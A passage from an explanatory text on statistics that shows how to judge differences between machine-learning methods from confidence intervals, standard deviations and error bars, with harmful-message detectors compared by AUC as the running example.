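The gap between two means needed for significance is always smaller than the gap needed to separate their confidence intervals. The intervals separate when the gap exceeds the sum of their margins, which allows for both means being wrong by their full margin in opposite directions. Because that rarely happens, significance requires only a gap larger than the square root of the sum of the squared margins. With equal standard errors, 95% intervals separate at a gap of 3.92 standard errors of a single mean, but 2.77 are enough for significance.

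If two 95% confidence intervals of equal width just touch, the means differ by 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors of the difference. Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010), in *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, calculate the p-value as 0.0056. With ten trials per model, it is 0.005. The p-value rises towards 0.05 as the standard errors become more unequal, reaching 0.009 if one is twice the other and 0.032 if it is ten times the other.

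Simulations agree with the calculation. In one set of 10,000 comparisons in the ecology paper *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from identical populations overlapped 99.5% of the time. A test that requires the intervals to separate therefore has a false-positive rate of about 0.5% and will miss many real differences. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, advise against using overlap for formal testing unless the analyst knows its weaknesses and lacks the information for a proper test.

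*A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists several false readings of intervals, including the common belief that 95% of future estimates will fall inside the interval from one study. If the laboratory ran ten new trials of C, their mean would have only about an 86% chance of falling inside an interval built from the first ten, because the old and new means both contain error, which introduces the same factor of √2.

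A reader who has only a plot can use a better rule of thumb. Cumming (2008) suggests in *Inference by eye* that two independent 95% intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the mean to the end of the bar) before the p-value rises to 0.05. The intervals for B and C overlap by 0.0013, less than a fifth of an arm, so a reader using this rule would correctly conclude that B and C differ. The intervals for A and B overlap by more than a whole arm, and the p-value for that comparison is 0.20.

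Researchers can also plot shorter intervals. Two 83.4% confidence intervals of equal length just touch when the p-value is 0.05, so some statisticians recommend 84% intervals for plots. For the detectors, such intervals extend 0.0047 in each direction. B's interval ends at 0.853, below the start of C's at 0.856, but A's and B's still overlap.

No single confidence level works for every set of estimates, however, because the right level depends on the ratio of the standard errors and the correlation between the estimates. Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, therefore run the tests first and then search for a level at which overlap gives the same results. In a political science experiment with 30 comparisons of interest, overlap of the 95% intervals disagreed with the tests on seven, but any level from 82% to 86% matched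 all 30. For the three detectors, any level from about 64% to 93% would match the results of Tukey's test. If no level matches every test, their software identifies the pairs for which overlap is misleading.

### Matched trials can differ while their intervals overlap widely

Overlap is even less informative when the trials are matched. In the earlier example with four batches of messages, C beat A in every batch, by 0.014, 0.021, 0.019 and 0.022. But the batches varied so much in difficulty that the interval for A's mean runs from 0.803 to 0.881 and the one for C's from 0.817 to 0.905. Each interval contains the other method's mean. The interval for the average difference, calculated from the four differences, runs from 0.013 to 0.025, and the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.002.

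Separate intervals for two methods include the variation between batches, which cancels when one method's scores are subtracted from the other's. Maghsoodloo and Huang give the limit on how much two intervals can overlap before the difference stops being significant, as a percentage of the whole range the intervals cover. For intervals of equal width from independent trials, the limit is 17%. It rises to 63% if the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.9, and approaches 100% as the correlation approaches 1.

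Readers therefore need to know how the researchers designed the trials, and many don't think to ask. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 people who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals adjusted a figure until two means looked just significantly different. Many had severe misconceptions. They did not distinguish well between confidence intervals and standard errors, or appreciate that it matters whether the means come from independent groups or repeated measurements. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* cites a finding, apparently from the same survey, that 31.5% of authors misread such bars.

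In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) advise readers to look for error bars that relate directly to the effect of interest. When two methods are compared, that means one interval for the difference between them, which accounts for the matching and which readers can compare with zero.

### What separate intervals leave open

The intervals for A and C do not overlap. Non-overlap is a strict criterion for comparing two methods, so it is strong evidence that their true means differ under the conditions of the trials. But if all trials share their test cases or training data, the intervals may be too narrow for questions about new messages or new training sets, and the gap between them may be weak evidence of a difference there.

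Separate intervals also don't show that the comparison was fair. Suppose the laboratory tried 20 settings for C on its validation data and used the default settings for A. If the true mean AUCs of the possible settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.010, the best of 20 will on average be 0.019 better than a typical setting, which is C's entire lead over A. The gain from tuning is real, but A might have gained as much from the same effort. All ten trials of C use the chosen settings, so neither their spread nor the width of the interval reflects this advantage. Oh cites research by Bouthillier and colleagues in which the variation from choosing settings was often comparable to the improvements papers report.

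Leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training, can produce much larger false gains. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* measured this effect in blood samples from 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Each sample had 22,277 measurements of gene activity. When the researchers used everyone's diagnosis to pick the most informative measurements before dividing the data, the AUC was 0.998. When they picked the measurements within each training fold, with the same folds and kind of model, it was 0.711. Choosing measurements by how much they varied, without looking at the diagnoses, caused no such inflation.

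The same study found leakage in data sets with several recordings per person. Splitting the data by recording instead of by person let a model partly recognise individuals. On voice recordings, the AUC was 0.892 when the data were split by recording and 0.780 when they were split by person. In another data set, used to predict disease severity, only the grouping of the recordings changed, and R², the share of variation that the model explains, fell from 0.105 to −0.037, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone.

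Test data can leak into training in the same way if a collection of harmful messages contains slightly reworded copies of one message, with some in the training set and others in the test set. A method that memorises messages would benefit more in every trial than one that learns general patterns, so its confidence interval would be both high and narrow.

Given enough trials, even a trivial gap will separate two intervals, which is why researchers set an equivalence margin.

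Comparing more methods also makes it more likely that some intervals will separate by chance. Suppose ten methods are equally good and each has many trials. At least one pair of intervals will be separate if the best and worst means are more than 3.92 standard errors apart. The probability of such a gap is about 14%, based on the studentized range, the distribution behind Tukey's test.

With three equally good methods, the risk that at least one pair of 95% intervals separates is only about 1.5%, and it stays below 5% for up to five methods. Requiring 95% intervals to separate is therefore stricter than Tukey's test for up to five methods and more lenient for six or more. The 84% intervals give much less protection, since with ten equally good methods at least one pair would separate in about 60% of experiments.

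### What a plus-or-minus figure means

Tables usually give a number after a plus-or-minus sign instead of error bars, and its meaning varies from paper to paper. In *CardioLens* (2026), which evaluates AI models on heart scans, the number is the standard deviation, calculated in one table from three inference runs without retraining and in another from three independently trained models. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), the shaded regions in the main plots extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, calculated from 20 runs. If the true standard deviation were 0.010, reporting the standard deviation would give about ±0.010, while reporting 1.96 standard errors from 20 runs would give about ±0.004. A reader who compared these two numbers would conclude that one method was more than twice as stable, when only the convention and the number of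 runs differed.

Both papers specify which statistic they report, as conference checklists now require. The one reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) covers whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, how authors calculated it, and which sources of variation it captures, such as the data split or the starting weights.

*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives two reasons not to plot standard errors, even though they produce the smallest error bars. Readers may mistake them for the spread of the data, and the confidence level of the range they cover depends on the number of observations. One standard error either side of the mean is a 68% interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval comes close with 20 trials (93.5%) but gives only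 an 81% interval with three. A 95% interval for three trials extends 4.30 standard errors each way, or 0.025 if the standard deviation is 0.010.

The p-value implied by two error bars that just touch depends on the kind of bar, and according to Corotto's *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, the overlap rule works for no conventional kind. With ten trials of each method and equal standard deviations, bars of one standard error that just touch correspond to a p-value of 0.17, so a reader who treated separate bars as a sign of significance would find far too many differences. Bars of one standard deviation that just touch correspond to a p-value of 0.0003.

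Confidence intervals, even correct ones, can also make an effect look bigger than it is. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) compared them with prediction intervals, which show where individual outcomes are likely to fall. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, found that medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty made similar mistakes. Their judgments were more accurate when they saw both the uncertainty in the estimate and the spread of individual outcomes.

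For the detectors, the 95% confidence intervals for the means of A and C are clearly separated. But a single new trial should fall, with 95% probability, between 0.818 and 0.866 for A and between 0.837 and 0.885 for C, and these ranges overlap. A laboratory that trains each method once still has about a 9% chance of getting the better model from A.

### Why a standard deviation can be small

A small standard deviation across three trials is weak evidence that a method is reliable, though papers often present it as such, because an estimate from so few trials varies widely. If scores are normally distributed, the sample variance of three trials divided by the true variance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The chance that the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true one is therefore 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%.

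| Trials | Chance that the estimate is below half the true value | True values compatible with an estimate of 0.010 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 0.005 to 0.063 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.006 to 0.029 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.007 to 0.018 |

In a table of ten methods with three trials each, some standard deviations will be tiny by chance. If all ten methods were equally variable, the smallest estimated standard deviation would typically be about a quarter of the true value and the largest about 1.6 times the true value. An author could then describe one method as six times as stable as another when the two are equally stable.

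A high AUC also leaves less room for variation. An AUC of 0.85 means that a detector puts 15% of pairs in the wrong order, counting ties as half. If that share typically varies by a tenth of its value from trial to trial, the standard deviation is 0.015. At an AUC of 0.99, the same relative variation gives a standard deviation of only 0.001. Comparing the relative variation in the share of misordered pairs is therefore often more informative than comparing the variation in AUC itself. Symmetric error bars are also misleading near the maximum AUC of 1, since 0.99 ± 0.02 includes impossible values. The conference checklist warns against such bars.

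Leakage is harder to notice when it pushes the AUC close to its maximum of 1, because the scores then have little room to vary. The leaked AUC of 0.998 from the Parkinson's study is 0.002 below the maximum, and a standard deviation of one tenth of that gap would be 0.0002. A reader might take such consistent scores as a reason to trust the result.

Sometimes repeated trials give similar scores because changing the seed varies only part of the process. If a laboratory adapts one pretrained language model ten times, the trials do not include the variation that would come from pretraining it again. Software can also keep more of an experiment the same than the researcher intends. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* gives the example of GroupKFold, a function in the scikit-learn library that keeps each person's records together in one fold. Researchers commonly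 shuffle the rows of data before repeating cross-validation, but according to the study, this does not make GroupKFold divide people into new random folds. The scores may then be similar because the models were trained on the same people each time.

### The rule of two standard deviations

Some researchers use the standard deviation as a test of significance. In *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026) trained networks to compress the outlines of ink droplets into a few numbers. They used three seeds for every network and called a difference significant only if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation. When two methods have equal standard deviations, a difference passes this test exactly when bars extending one standard deviation either side of each mean don't overlap.

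The rule does not include the number of trials, although its strictness depends on that number. With n trials per method, a gap of two pooled standard deviations gives a t statistic of 2 × √(n ÷ 2).

| Trials per method | p-value for a gap of exactly two standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.94 |

The rule is slightly more lenient than an ordinary t-test at the 5% level with three trials, but far too strict with ten. C's lead over A is 1.9 standard deviations, so it would count as insignificant under the rule despite a p-value of 0.0005.

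Hashemi and colleagues' main result would pass any reasonable statistical test. They trained their network with and without a term that keeps similar shapes close together, then measured how well groups in the compressed data matched groups of similar shapes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the network scored 0.781 with the term and 0.063 without it, a difference of 13 pooled standard deviations.

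Their negative results are less secure. They acknowledge that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a smaller one. Even if two methods really differed by two standard deviations, three seeds of each would produce a gap above the threshold only a little more than half the time.

One of these negative results also depends on how the pooled standard deviation is calculated. The team compared networks that compress each shape into two numbers or five, and measured the error in predicting droplet shapes between recorded frames. The errors were 0.120 ± 0.001 and 0.136 ± 0.010. The usual pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances, here 0.0071, so the gap is about 2.25 pooled standard deviations and passes the rule. The paper lists the gap as 1.6, which matches adding the variances without halving them, and reports no significant difference. Welch's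 test supports the paper's conclusion, with a p-value of about 0.11, because nearly all the variation comes from one network and three trials are too few to estimate that network's variation well.

### Plots that show the comparison

A plot can show the result of a test directly, so readers don't have to work it out from separate bars. Walters (2025), in *Even More Thoughts on ML Method Comparisons*, objects to the "dreaded bold table", which lists average scores with the highest in bold. He argues that adding error bars to a bar chart does not help, because they do not show which differences are significant. A box plot that marks each significant pair works for two or three methods but becomes unreadable with more.

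Walters's alternative is a plot based on Tukey's HSD, with one horizontal interval per method. The method with the highest mean is blue, those that differ significantly from it are red, and the rest are grey. Dashed lines mark the ends of the blue interval. Walters used the plot to compare eight combinations of learning method and molecular description on six data sets from drug research.

Intervals of this kind for the detectors extend half of Tukey's threshold of 0.011 to either side of each mean. With equal numbers of trials, two intervals then separate exactly when Tukey's test finds a difference. The intervals are 0.836 to 0.848 for A, 0.842 to 0.854 for B and 0.855 to 0.867 for C, so C would be blue and the others red. The colours show only comparisons with the best method, so readers must check the intervals to see that A and B do not differ significantly. For the four matched batches,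 half of the threshold is 0.004, and the bars for A and C separate as they should. Corotto's comparative confidence intervals rest on the same idea, which he traces to the statistician John Tukey.

To compare two methods more closely, Walters draws a box plot of each one's scores and joins the scores from the same cross-validation fold with a line. The line is green if the method on the right did better and red if the one on the left did. A plot of A and C on the four batches would have four green lines, showing a consistent advantage that separate intervals don't show.

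Walters calculates his intervals from 25 cross-validation scores per method, so they do not fully account for shared training data. He also calls the grey methods in his plot equivalent to the best one, although the lack of a significant difference does not show that they are equivalent. One reader of his post argued that errors in the laboratory measurements used to train the models can make a statistically significant difference irrelevant. Walters replied that careful statistical comparison is still needed despite such errors. The reader then suggested widening the group of top methods to allow for them. Walters ran every method with its default settings and cautions that someone who knew a particular method well might improve its results significantly, which could change the colours in the plot.
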